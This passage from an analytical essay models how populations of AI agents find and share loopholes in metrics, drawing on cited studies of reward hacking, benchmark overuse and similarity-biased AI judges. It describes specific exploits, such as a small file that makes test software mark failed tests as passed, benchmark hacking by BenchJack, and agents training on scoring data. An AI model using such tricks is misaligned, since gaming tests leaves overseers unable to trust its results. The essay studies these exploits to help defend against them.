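A model's behavior can also change with the setting. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they learned to trick an automated test, for example by adding a settings file that reports failed tests as passed. They then gave other models the resulting code as examples for different problems. With three to ten examples of the settings-file trick, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 52–85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69–77%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5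 almost never did. The difference between the Anthropic and OpenAI models is the reverse of what Vaid found, although the model versions also differed.

An exploit can pass from one kind of model to another, even from a weak model to a much stronger one. A type A seller that could never have found loophole 6 may be able to use it after seeing a type B seller do so. If sellers can observe each other, a mixed population might therefore find a wide range of exploits, because its members search differently, and also use each one simultaneously, as people fear copies will.

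### How long does the agreement last?

Agents that start out making the same choice may later choose differently. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents hired trucking companies every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three of the 20 companies, and its load went to its highest-ranked choice with enough room left. Companies raised their prices when they had to turn loads away, and customers' ratings of each company accumulated over time.

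In five markets where every agent ran the same GPT model, many agents agreed from day one, when the most popular carrier was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 agents. The favorite differed between markets because the carriers were different. When the researchers kept the carriers the same and replaced GPT with Claude or Gemini, the most common first choice stayed the same.

Over the month, the three leading carriers' share of first choices fell from 79% to 42% on average, still far above the 18% that random choice would give. In one market, the initial favorite fell from 74% to about 12%. Popular carriers ran out of trucks, and the agents they turned away went elsewhere. When the researchers made prices change at a fifth of the speed, the favorite kept more of its share on the second day (41% instead of 23%) but ended the month at about the same level. They conclude that limited capacity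 broke up the agreement and that prices determined how quickly.

Ratings seem to have made no difference to the final concentration, which was about the same whether agents saw live ratings, fixed ratings or the carriers' true reliability. But reliability had no effect on whether a load arrived, so agents lost nothing by trusting a misleading score. The result might not hold in a market where bad service has consequences for the agents.

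Mixing the three companies' models also had little effect. The final share of the three leading carriers was 41% with a mix and 46% with GPT alone, but with only five mixed markets, the gap could be due to chance. A small effect is to be expected if all the models prefer the same carrier to begin with. Showing agents how much room each carrier had left worked much better. It brought the share down to 29% and roughly doubled the shippers' gains, because the agents no longer crowded onto one carrier on the first day.

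Small differences among agents still helped. When every shipper could choose among all 20 carriers and ranked them with the same fixed formula, only 23% of loads got a truck, compared with around 90% when AI agents chose. The AI agents had different priorities, such as low cost or high reliability, and some randomness in their answers. Even copies of a single model can avoid the worst crowding if their users want different things.

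Choosing a carrier is not an exploit, but the study suggests that sellers would stop using the same loophole only if something ran out or became more expensive as more of them used it. This might happen with fake reviews, whose price should rise if many sellers buy them from a few suppliers. Other loopholes have no such limit. For example, any number of sellers can open new accounts to escape a bad score.

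Competition for rank could even keep the agents using the same exploit. If all 100 sellers buy top ratings, none of them moves ahead of the others, but any seller that stops will fall to the bottom of the list. Unlike the freight agents, which had a reason to leave the crowded carrier, these sellers would have a reason to keep using the loophole until the keeper closes it.

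## Can similarity among agents make a metric last longer?

Similarity can also protect a metric. When many candidates compete for the best score, luck inflates the winner's score less if the candidates are alike. This doesn't help against loopholes, which raise scores without luck. When every agent uses the same exploit, whoever maintains the metric can stop them all with one repair, but the repair helps only if it comes before most of the harm.

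### Luck and the best score

Suppose 1,000 AI agents take the same test of 1,000 questions, and each would get 75% right if it answered every possible question of this kind. Their scores still vary because each agent happens to do better or worse on these particular questions. This noise has a standard deviation σ of about 1.4 percentage points. The top scorer mostly got lucky, so its score overstates how well it will do next time.

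If k agents are equally good and the correlation between any two agents' noise is ρ, the best score is too high by about

σ√(1 − ρ) √(2 ln k).

The factor √(1 − ρ) appears because similar agents share some of the noise in their scores. A test that happens to suit all of them raises every score together, which doesn't change their ranking and averages out over many tests. Only the unshared noise, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², affects which agent wins.

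With k = 1,000, √(2 ln k) is about 3.7. If the agents' noise is independent, the winner's score is therefore about 3.7σ too high, or 5 points. If ρ is 0.75, √(1 − ρ) is one half, and the inflation falls to 1.9σ, or 2.5 points. (The formula runs a little high for groups of this size. The exact figures are 3.2σ and 1.6σ.)

### Why old image tests kept working

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, used the same idea to explain why two public test sets for image classifiers, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, stayed useful after almost a decade of reuse. Researchers often used earlier scores to decide what to try next, which in theory could have made the scores nearly meaningless. But the classifiers that did better on the old tests also did better on fresh images collected by another group.

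Mania and colleagues' explanation was that the classifiers were very alike. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers on 50,000 images. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. With the same accuracies but independent mistakes, they would have agreed on 62%. For two classifiers of average accuracy, agreement of 85% corresponds to a noise correlation of about 0.59, which would reduce the best score's inflation by about 36%.

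They then calculated how many classifiers could be evaluated on the test set with a 95% probability that every measured accuracy would be within one percentage point of its true value. The standard calculation, which ignores similarity, gives 257,397. Taking similarity into account raises this at least fourfold, to over a million. Under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every classifier and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the number rises to about 100 million.

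Their theorem makes the role of similarity explicit. For k classifiers and n test images, the probability that at least one score is off by ε or more is at most

2N_η e^(−nε²/2) + 2k e^(−(nε/4) ln(1 + ε/(4(1 − η)))).

Here η is a level of agreement between 0 and 1, and N_η is the smallest number of reference classifiers needed to represent all k classifiers. Each of the k classifiers must agree at least η of the time with a reference that is no more accurate than it is, and with one that is no less accurate. The term with N_η covers the risk that a reference's score is badly off. The term with k covers the risk that some classifier's score differs greatly from its reference's, and it shrinks to zero as η approaches 1. For k identical copies, one reference is enough, and the bound becomes 2e^(−nε²/2) however large k is, because every copy gets the same score.

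The theorem assumes that nobody picked a classifier after seeing test scores. If people use the scores to pick classifiers, the error can grow like √(k/n) in the worst case, compared with √(ln k/n) for classifiers fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues showed that similarity can help here too, but the condition is stricter because all the classifiers the researcher might have tried, under any possible sequence of scores, have to be similar enough.

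### Overused benchmarks since then

Those classifiers are long obsolete, but recent work also finds that chance does limited damage to a test in ordinary use. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) chose models' training settings by their scores on the test set itself, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. Tuning on the test set reliably raised scores, but usually by less than the noise from other sources, such as how the data happened to be split. When they tuned every model this way, the ranking barely changed.

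AI agents that do research seem to behave similarly. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents running Claude models develop machine-learning models for eight tasks. The agents made up to several hundred attempts per task, all scored on the same hidden data, yet the scores stayed close to those on data reserved for a final check. The agents' successful strategies were simple. A fresh agent given only a 32-token description of a strategy matched the original result in 38 of 41 cases. Bertran and colleagues think the agents overfitted so little because their strategies were simple, and they consider this compatible with the explanation based on similarity.

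But similarity protects a metric only if everyone takes the same test. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck affected scores, the researchers entered one of their own models twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard.

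The copies scored differently because different people had judged them on different questions. As a result, ρ in the formula was close to zero even though the models were identical. The same is true of our rating platform, where each seller has its own customers. If 100 copies sell there, some will get easier customers than others, and the top seller's rating will be about as inflated as it would be in a diverse population.

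Tests that report many results may also wear out faster. Developers who ignore everything except a new record in the overall score learn little about the hidden test questions when there is only one ranking. But if users can weigh speed, accuracy and safety as they like, many more candidates can rank first under some weighting, and developers learn a little more about the questions from each one. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the number of questions needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches a ceiling. For k candidates, it rises from on the order of ln k with a fixed number of criteria to on the order of √k with about ln k criteria. For a million candidates, ln k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

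They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. For each attack, they created thousands of programs that each used a random rule to send questions to one of two models, then combined the most successful rules by majority vote. When the attacker could see results for each task, the combined program came first on the reused questions, but not on fresh ones, in 95% of trials on average. When the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record, this happened in 49% of trials.

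These attacks needed some diversity to work. A rule for choosing between two models can change the score only on questions where their results differ, so Allouah and Duchi chose pairs of models with complementary mistakes. With two identical models, all the programs would have scored the same. But the attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes the same problem. They suggest similarity among models as one possible reason why normal development might not cause it.

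### A loophole isn't luck

Mania and colleagues' theorem limits the gap between an agent's score on one set of questions and its score on fresh questions marked the same way. An agent that exploits a loophole may score equally well on both sets.

*SWE-bench*, for example, runs tests on agents' fixes for bugs in real software. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-line file that an agent can add to its answer. The testing software loads the file automatically, and the file changes every recorded test result to a pass. This would work just as well on new bugs, so the agent's scores on old and new tasks would agree. The theorem would hold, but the metric would be worthless. In the notation M = G + ξ from the first section, the theorem concerns how precisely a test measures M, whereas a loophole increases ξ.

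Such flaws are common. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an AI system that looks for ways to score well without doing the work, and ran it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task, and it identified 219 separate flaws. If every agent is a copy of a model that can exploit one of these flaws, statistical similarity doesn't protect the keeper.

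A shared exploit can still do less damage to a ranking than one that only a few agents use. If it adds 0.3 to every seller's average rating, the sellers stay in the same order and customers can still find the best ones. This is probably also why the ranking of models held up when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set. They cite other work in which a single model deliberately tuned this way reached the top ranks of several leaderboards.

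But the exploit has to help everyone equally, and the scale must have room at the top. If ratings stop at 5 and the exploit adds a full point, every seller that deserves at least a 4 ends up with a 5. BenchJack's near-perfect scores would leave almost no differences to rank agents by.

### One repair for everyone

The other way in which similarity might help is that the keeper has less to fix. Let s be the share of agents using an exploit, D the damage per day if every agent used it, and T the number of days until the keeper repairs it. The total harm is

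H = s × D × T,

and the harm from several exploits adds up. Suppose that each of 100 sellers does one unit of harm per day while it exploits the metric, so D is 100, and that a repair takes five days. In the homogeneous population, all 100 sellers use the same exploit. In the diverse one, there are ten exploits, and a different group of ten sellers uses each.

| Assumption | Harm from one exploit | Harm from ten exploits |
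|---|---|---|
| The keeper repairs all exploits at once | 500 | 500 |
| The keeper repairs one exploit at a time | 500 | 2,750 |
| The keeper repairs all at once, but has to notice each exploit first | 660 | 1,550 |
| Sellers do all their harm on the first day | 100 | 100 |
| Harm grows with the square of the number exploiting, and the ten exploits come at different times | 500 | 50 |

If all repairs take equally long and can run in parallel, the two populations do equal harm. If the keeper can repair only one exploit at a time, the homogeneous population does less harm, because the last group of sellers in the diverse population keeps cheating for 50 days. In general, when repairs happen one at a time, m exploits of equal size do (m + 1)/2 times as much harm as one exploit that everyone uses.

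Similarity also helps when the keeper has to notice the exploits. The table assumes that each cheating seller has a 1% chance per day of giving its exploit away, perhaps because a customer complains in enough detail. On average, the keeper then notices the big exploit after 1.6 days and each of the ten small ones after 10.5 days. It would notice the first small exploit as quickly as the big one, since 100 sellers are cheating in both cases, but this would expose only a tenth of the cheating.

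Clustering might help even more if people would dismiss a single case as an accident but notice a pattern in a hundred similar ones. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people could often detect failures only by examining many records of AI agents' behavior together. The duplicate reports sent to the Linux developers formed a pattern of this kind.

The advantage disappears if the damage is done before the keeper can react, as when a seller builds up a good reputation, commits one large fraud and leaves. It reverses if harm grows faster than the number of cheaters, which can happen when customers abandon the platform. In the last row of the table, harm per day is the square of the number of sellers cheating at once, divided by 100. A hundred sellers cheating together for five days then do ten times as much harm as ten groups of ten that each cheat for five days at different times. With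 a tolerance of 20%, the big exploit would also make the ranking useless for those five days, while the small ones never would.

The sellers may look for another loophole after each repair. In the earlier example, type A sellers can find only loopholes 1 to 5, so a keeper facing only them has to make at most five repairs. A mix of types A and B could require ten. The keeper can therefore outlast sellers of a single type more easily, provided the metric survives each exploit long enough for the keeper to fix it.

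### When nobody is honest

An exploit that everyone uses can be easier to notice, for the reasons above, or harder. Suppose honest sellers have an average rating of 4.2 and sellers who use an exploit average 4.8. If ten of 100 sellers use it, they stand out from the other 90. If all 100 do, the platform's average rises to 4.8, and the metric's keeper may conclude that service has improved.

The keeper can compare each seller's rating with its past ratings, and should be suspicious if every rating jumps in the same week. But if the sellers all switched to a new AI model that week, better service could reasonably explain the jump, because new models are often much better than old ones.

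The keeper of a metric can sometimes create an honest comparison group. In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave their research agents the data used for scoring and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents' results on that data were more than 10% better than on data they had never seen. Many of the agents had trained their models on the scoring data.

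The researchers then gave fresh agents a short description of each strategy but not the scoring data, and these agents could not reproduce the inflated results. When the researchers treated a failure to reproduce a result as a sign of cheating, they caught all 38 inflated checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. The fresh agents ran the same model as the ones that had cheated, so a copy can be a good comparison if it lacks the means to cheat.

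For this to work, the keeper has to know what to withhold. Bertran and colleagues knew the scoring data were the weak point because they had created the weakness. If the loophole is in the scoring program, as it is in SWE-bench, a fresh copy may find and use it too. On our platform, a keeper could run a few copies in a trial market where large sales count for more, but it would know to change that rule only if it already suspected value imbalance.

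### Can the keeper use the same model?

If the sellers are all copies of one AI model, the keeper can run that model too. Before the platform opens, the keeper could have a type A agent make 500 attempts to find loopholes in the rating score. The agent would have a more than 99.9% chance of finding all five loopholes that type A can find. Once the keeper closed those five, a hundred type A sellers would find nothing. The keeper's agent would miss loopholes 6 to 10, but this is harmless as long as everyone who might exploit the metric has the same blind spots.

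Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by having BenchJack attack a benchmark, patch it and attack it again. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks open to hacking fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and two of them had no hackable tasks left within three rounds. These results are good evidence that AI can repair metrics quickly, but a different kind of searcher might find exploits that BenchJack missed.

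The 50 type B sellers in a mixed population would be such searchers. After the keeper's repairs, they would still find 3.2 of the other five loopholes on average. Even one type B seller could be enough if the other 99 copy its exploit. An exploit found by a person, or by a new model with different blind spots, could have the same effect. Checking only with the dominant model therefore protects the keeper well against the current population but leaves it badly prepared for newcomers.

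The danger is greater if the same model also designs the metric. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) considers software that AI builds, defends and tests. He applies Littlewood and Miller's formula for two programs to the builder and the checker. If the builder tends to leave flaws where the checker overlooks them, more flaws escape than if their errors were independent. Ghanem argues that this is likely when both come from the same model, because a model that writes a flawed pattern should also be likely to accept it when reviewing code.

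Ghanem proposes measuring the problem by dividing the share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses by the share it misses among flaws from an independent source. For example, a builder might leave a flaw in 10% of the tasks it writes, and the checker might miss 20% of flaws that other people planted. If the two failed independently, 2% of tasks would contain an undetected flaw. If the checker instead misses 60% of the builder's own flaws, 6% of tasks would contain one, and the ratio would be 3. Studies have found that different AI-written programs fail together, but Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured this across building, defending and testing, so his central claim is still a hypothesis.

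Running the same checker again may not help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes how often several models trained on the same data all get the same case wrong. Training again can correct a mistake that comes from random choices during training, but not one that comes from a lack of relevant examples in the data. Suppose one case in 1,000 is of a certain rare kind, and the models share a training set of 1,000 cases. The set has a 37% chance of containing no example of this kind, and then even a hundred models have nothing to learn it from. Increasing the data to 5,000 cases lowers this chance to 0.7%. A keeper facing such a gap needs new information or a different checker.

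### Judges that prefer their own kind

Keepers may also use AI to judge the agents' work directly, for example by having a model read sellers' messages to customers. Similarity then creates another loophole. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. They also used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to the models it judged. Their measure counts how much more often two models choose the same option than independent models with the same accuracy would.

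All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. These models are now old, and the correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. But the likely mechanism is that a judge accepts mistakes it would have made itself.

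If our platform's keeper used such a judge, the judge's mistakes would benefit every member of a population of similar sellers. In a mixed population, sellers that run the judge's own model would have an unfair advantage, and the others would have a reason to switch to that model. The judge could therefore make the population more homogeneous.

Switching to a judge from a different company may not solve the problem. A comparison of 130 models by Goel and colleagues supports the earlier finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so they are less likely to explain it. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

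He therefore also recommends tools that follow fixed rules, such as programs that scan code for known errors. These tools don't learn from the same data as the language models, so there is no particular reason to expect them to have the same blind spots. On our platform, a simple program could exclude any rating without a matching payment. This would stop sellers from inventing reviews, whatever model they run. But the program would enforce only the rule as written, so it would still count a five-star rating from a friend who paid for a small purchase.

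## What changes when another search costs almost nothing?

In the first coverage calculation, each seller made only one attempt. If attempts take little effort, each seller will make many. The result then depends on whether the loopholes a type misses are impossible for it to find or just very hard.

If type A sellers can find only loopholes 1 to 5 and type B sellers only loopholes 6 to 10, ten attempts each are enough for 100 type A sellers to find all five within their reach, and for an even mix of the two types to find almost all ten. More attempts change nothing after that. But suppose a type A seller has a 0.0005 probability per attempt of finding each of loopholes 6 to 10, and a type B seller has the same probability for each of loopholes 1 to 5.

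| Attempts per seller | Type A only, true blind spots | Type A only, small chance | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.97 | 10.0 |

The mix finds nearly the same number of loopholes under both assumptions. If type A sellers have true blind spots, more searching widens the gap between the populations to five loopholes, where it stays. If they instead have a small chance of finding the hard loopholes, the gap grows at first and then almost disappears, so adding a second type only saves effort. To have a 99% chance of finding a given hard loophole, 100 type A sellers need about 9,200 attempts in total, while the mix needs about 450.

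The probabilities are invented, but 0.02 is within the range found in one benchmark. *EvilGenie* (2025), which gives coding agents opportunities to cheat on programming tests, reports rates between 0% and 3.4% for particular cheats. Some of the 0% rates may be due to too few runs to detect a small chance of cheating.

### Old bugs get cheap, new ones don't

Fuzzers again provide the best data on how discoveries grow with effort. Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two of them on nearly 300 open-source programs in *Fuzzing* and proposed two main laws. The first is that finding each additional bug in the same amount of time requires exponentially more machines. If one extra bug takes twice the machines, two extra bugs take four times as many. The second is that twice the machines find the same bugs in half the time. With 512 machines instead of one, the time to find the same bugs in a set of 25 programs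 fell from 5 hours and 40 minutes to under a minute.

The researchers simulated 512 machines by dividing every time stamp in the records of single-machine runs by 512. This makes the second law true by construction, as long as every machine instantly shares what it learns with the others. In a small follow-up, 32 fuzzers that actually ran in parallel without sharing did little better than 32 fuzzers that learn nothing from earlier inputs. Rival sellers who keep their discoveries secret may therefore gain less from extra searching than the second law implies.

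The first law says more about the world. If one attempt finds bug i with probability p_i, then n attempts find, on average,

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

bugs. If all bugs were equally hard, n attempts would find most of them at about the same time. But a few bugs are common and a great many are rare, so each doubling of effort uncovers only the next layer. Suppose the most obvious loophole has a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on without end. Then 1,000 attempts find about 10 loopholes, 2,000 find about 11 and a million find about 20.

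Under these conditions, a second method becomes more valuable as search gets cheaper. Suppose the second method can find just as many loopholes, with the same probabilities, and none of them are on the first method's list. Five hundred attempts with each method find about 19 loopholes in total, while the first method alone would need about 300,000 attempts to find as many. Real lists overlap, so this is the extreme case, but it shows that more searching closes the gap in the table only because that example has just ten loopholes, each with at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of being found per attempt. Böhme and Falk advise testers to build smarter fuzzers instead of adding machines.

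Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) suggest in *UniFuzz* that their results could threaten Böhme and Falk's laws. Their system, later renamed UltraFuzz, coordinates fuzzing on up to 128 processor cores. On average, it found 9–28% more paths through a program than a single core did with the same total computing time. The threat is fairly weak, because they trace the gain to how AFL, the underlying fuzzer, divides its effort. AFL spends more time on an input that has just led to a new path, and parallel copies gave this extra time to more of the promising inputs, which made the search more efficient. Even so, with 32 times the computing, the system found only 1.3 to 4.6 times as many paths, depending on the program.

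In the same data, the results for a program called freetype fit the first law less well. Each doubling of computing added more new paths than the one before, from 335 the first time to 4,620 the fifth. Paths aren't bugs, and this growth must slow eventually, but a search can apparently speed up for a while after it reaches a new part of the code.

The longest record comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests most of its projects about once a day. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.12 million sessions on 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The rate dropped below 5% at the 26th session and then stayed around 2% for more than 2,000 sessions.

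If every doubling of effort added the same number of bugs, the rate should have kept falling in inverse proportion to the number of sessions, to well under 0.1% by the 1,000th. It didn't, probably because developers kept changing the code. Shirai and colleagues cite a study that traced 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing to recent changes. A keeper who often adjusts the scoring rule, even to close loopholes, may likewise keep introducing new loopholes that are easy to find.

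How quickly a search stops finding flaws also depends on who is searching. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) model the number of flaws found per week as falling with t^−α, where t is the number of weeks so far. When α is 1, each doubling of time adds the same number of flaws, as in the first law. A searcher with a higher α eventually finds almost no more flaws, while one with a lower α keeps finding them. From earlier studies, they took an α of 2 to 4 for a simple fuzzer and about 0.4 for all the people in a bug bounty program combined.

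The estimated initial rate was 85.5 flaws a week for the fuzzer and 6 for the crowd. If the fuzzer's α is 3, it finds only about 43 flaws after the first week, however long it runs, and the crowd passes that total in about 16 weeks. Running the fuzzer faster would only make it reach that limit sooner. The two rates come from different software, and the crowd was more skilled as well as more varied, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity. But it suggests that making many more attempts helps a varied population much more than a narrow one.

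### One model, ten thousand attempts

Language models show a similar pattern. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at the same problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. One model solved 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from solving 0.02% of programming contest problems with one attempt each to 7.1% with 10,000. These models are long obsolete, but it still holds that copies of one model, each with a little randomness, can solve far more problems than a single copy does.

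*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the gains come slowly. For each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as it does for each loophole in the running example. Progress on the whole set is slower because some problems have tiny success rates. This is essentially Böhme and Falk's explanation, applied to language models.

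The running example also assumes that attempts by copies are independent, which seems to be a good approximation for repeated sampling. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzed five sessions in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 math problems 256 times. A problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, and the correlation left after accounting for difficulty was below 0.001. Copies fail together on a problem mostly because it is hard for that model.

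True blind spots are harder to establish. Brown and colleagues found a good candidate in the Pythia family, where eight models solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because their training included less code. Failing 10,000 times at one problem is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 3,300, but failing at every problem is much stronger evidence of a blind spot.

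Other apparent blind spots disappear when the search method changes. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a way to make a model's answers differ more from one another. In one set of school math problems, ten ordinary samples solved none of a group of 61, while ten of the more varied samples solved 54% of them at least once. The method didn't help on problems the model already solved more than about a third of the time. In a harder set, it solved only 17% of the problems that ordinary sampling never solved.

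More attempts sometimes achieve nothing. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* described giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten very difficult math problems it had never solved. GPT-5 solved none of them, and Epoch estimated that all existing models together would stay below 70% on FrontierMath.

New models broke that ceiling. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* documents an earlier step in more detail. All previous models had together solved 13 of the 48 hardest problems, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and four more. Because GPT-5.2 Pro was better as well as different, this isn't a clean test of diversity. But even if last year's model has failed to break a metric in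 a million attempts, the next model may break it on the first day.

Researchers disagree about whether gains eventually stop for a given model. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) sampled 21 models up to 1,024 times and found the first signs of a plateau. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* instead gave agents longer attempts. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of a plateau.

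*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports plateaus for models from every release period it examined. It also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at inference to match the larger one. Both institutes could be right about the tasks and budgets they studied. In either case, extra search lets a weaker model find some of the loopholes a stronger one can, so a population's members become more alike in what they can find.

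### Nearly simultaneous without being alike

When searching takes almost no effort, the larger effect is on how soon sellers find a loophole. If a seller finds a loophole once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 days at one attempt a day, but only about 2.4 hours at 10,000 attempts a day.

When every seller searches faster, the gaps between their discoveries shrink by the same factor. If 100 sellers search independently at one attempt a day each, the first finds the loophole after about ten days, and half have found it after almost two years. At 10,000 attempts a day each, the first finds it in about a minute and a half, and half have found it within two hours.

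The keeper does not repair loopholes faster just because the sellers search faster. The next table shows how many of the 100 sellers know the loophole by the time the keeper repairs it, assumed to be five days after the first discovery, as in the earlier harm calculation. Strong searchers have a 0.001 chance of finding the loophole per attempt, and weak ones have a 0.0001 chance.

| Population | 1 attempt a day | 10,000 attempts a day |
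|---|---|---|
| 100 strong searchers | 1.5 | 100 |
| 50 strong, 50 weak | 1.3 | 99.7 |
| 50 strong, 50 with a true blind spot | 1.2 | 50 |

At the slow speed, the keeper usually has to deal with one or two sellers, whatever the population. At the fast speed, sellers who search independently and never copy each other still arrive at practically the same time, even when their abilities differ tenfold. Half of them stay out only if they have a true blind spot.

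Extra searches shrink the difference between identical and diverse populations. In the discussion of tolerance, when each agent had a 10% chance of success, only identical agents had a real prospect of breaking a metric with a 50% tolerance. If extra searches raise that chance to 99%, both populations almost always break it. Correlation between agents matters most when success is uncertain, and extra searches remove much of the uncertainty.

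An agent that finds an exploit still may not use it. In one of Roth and colleagues' experiments, agents played a series of games and remembered the earlier ones. Three of five models cheated, often only after several games, and once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. The other two never cheated. Longer experience can therefore turn occasional cheating into a habit, but a population may still include agents that don't cheat.

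Agents that learn from rewards may also come to favor the same exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the first exploit to spread during training was usually the one with the highest "exposure", meaning how often the model tried it multiplied by how often the AI judge accepted it. The time an exploit took to spread was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure.

In four runs, the researchers gave the model one trick that it tried often and another that it tried less often but the judge accepted more often. The more common trick spread first in every run, but by the end of training the more accepted one had replaced it in three of the four. In the fourth, the model stopped trying the better trick before it could spread. An agent's habits therefore seem to determine which trick it uses first, while the metric has more influence on which it uses later. With enough training, agents with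 different habits could converge on whatever the metric rewards most.

That practice can take many attempts. Before any special preparation, the model produced one of 14 known tricks in 19 of 174,760 responses. In the main runs, a trick needed at least 234 rewarded responses before it spread. At the unprepared model's rate, collecting 234 would take more than two million responses, even if the judge accepted every trick. That is at least 28 times as many responses as a training run contained. The researchers therefore planted the tricks, which would be unnecessary if responses cost almost nothing.

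### Who bothers to search?

When search is expensive, the prospect of duplicating someone else's work should keep some searchers away. Suppose only the first seller to find a loophole gains $1,000 from it, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and everyone who finds it is equally likely to be first. If an attempt costs $10, it pays to add attempts until there are about 80. At 10 cents per attempt, it pays until there are about 10,000. Around 200 of those would find the loophole, so nearly all the discoveries would be duplicates, but searching would still break even.

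Many sellers can use the same loophole in most cases in our market, so the number of rivals hardly matters. If each attempt to find a hard loophole has a 0.0005 chance of success and the gain is $1,000, an attempt is worth 50 cents on average. Nobody looks for it when an attempt costs $10, but everybody might at 10 cents. Manheim's reason for agents to spread out is that untouched factors are easier and more rewarding to manipulate. This also matters less when an agent can afford to try the crowded factors too.

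The price of an attempt varies widely. In 2024, Brown and colleagues paid between 0.7 and 17 cents per attempt at fixing a software issue. Five attempts by the cheapest model solved more issues than one attempt by either of two stronger models, at less than a third of the cost. In 2026, an attempt at a harder task costs more because the agent does far more work. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets* summarizes tests in which a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and $60 at most. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that AI tools for checking whole software projects were still much more expensive to run than conventional tools.

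Diversity is worth more in the running example when each attempt costs more. At 0.7 cents per attempt, the 450 attempts that the mix needs cost about $3 and the 9,200 that type A needs cost about $65, a difference hardly anyone would care about. At $5 per attempt, they cost about $2,200 and $46,000.

A larger budget may also add few successes. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested agents on business-logic flaws, which are mistakes in what an application allows people to do and so resemble the loopholes in a rating system. The main test allowed each attempt 20 minutes and $5, or at most $7,920 for all 1,584 attempts. In a further test with larger budgets, only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded, and five of those stayed within the original limits. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its attempts, so a seller may be unable to use the most capable model,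 however much it spends.

Varied answers have also become easy to get. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found that asking a model for several answers at once, or one after another with the earlier answers in view, gave more varied results than separate requests. Quality was similar and the budget was the same. Switching models also helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, of the models it compared, none gave the most varied answers to every question.

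If variety is that easy to get, each seller can have it. Suppose 100 sellers each use both method A and method B. After 100 attempts with each method, the average seller knows 8.7 of the ten loopholes. This population finds as many loopholes as the mix does, but its members are as alike as copies, so most of them can also use the same exploit at once. A population has to choose between finding many loopholes and using the same one simultaneously only while each agent is limited to one method.

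### Costs that don't fall

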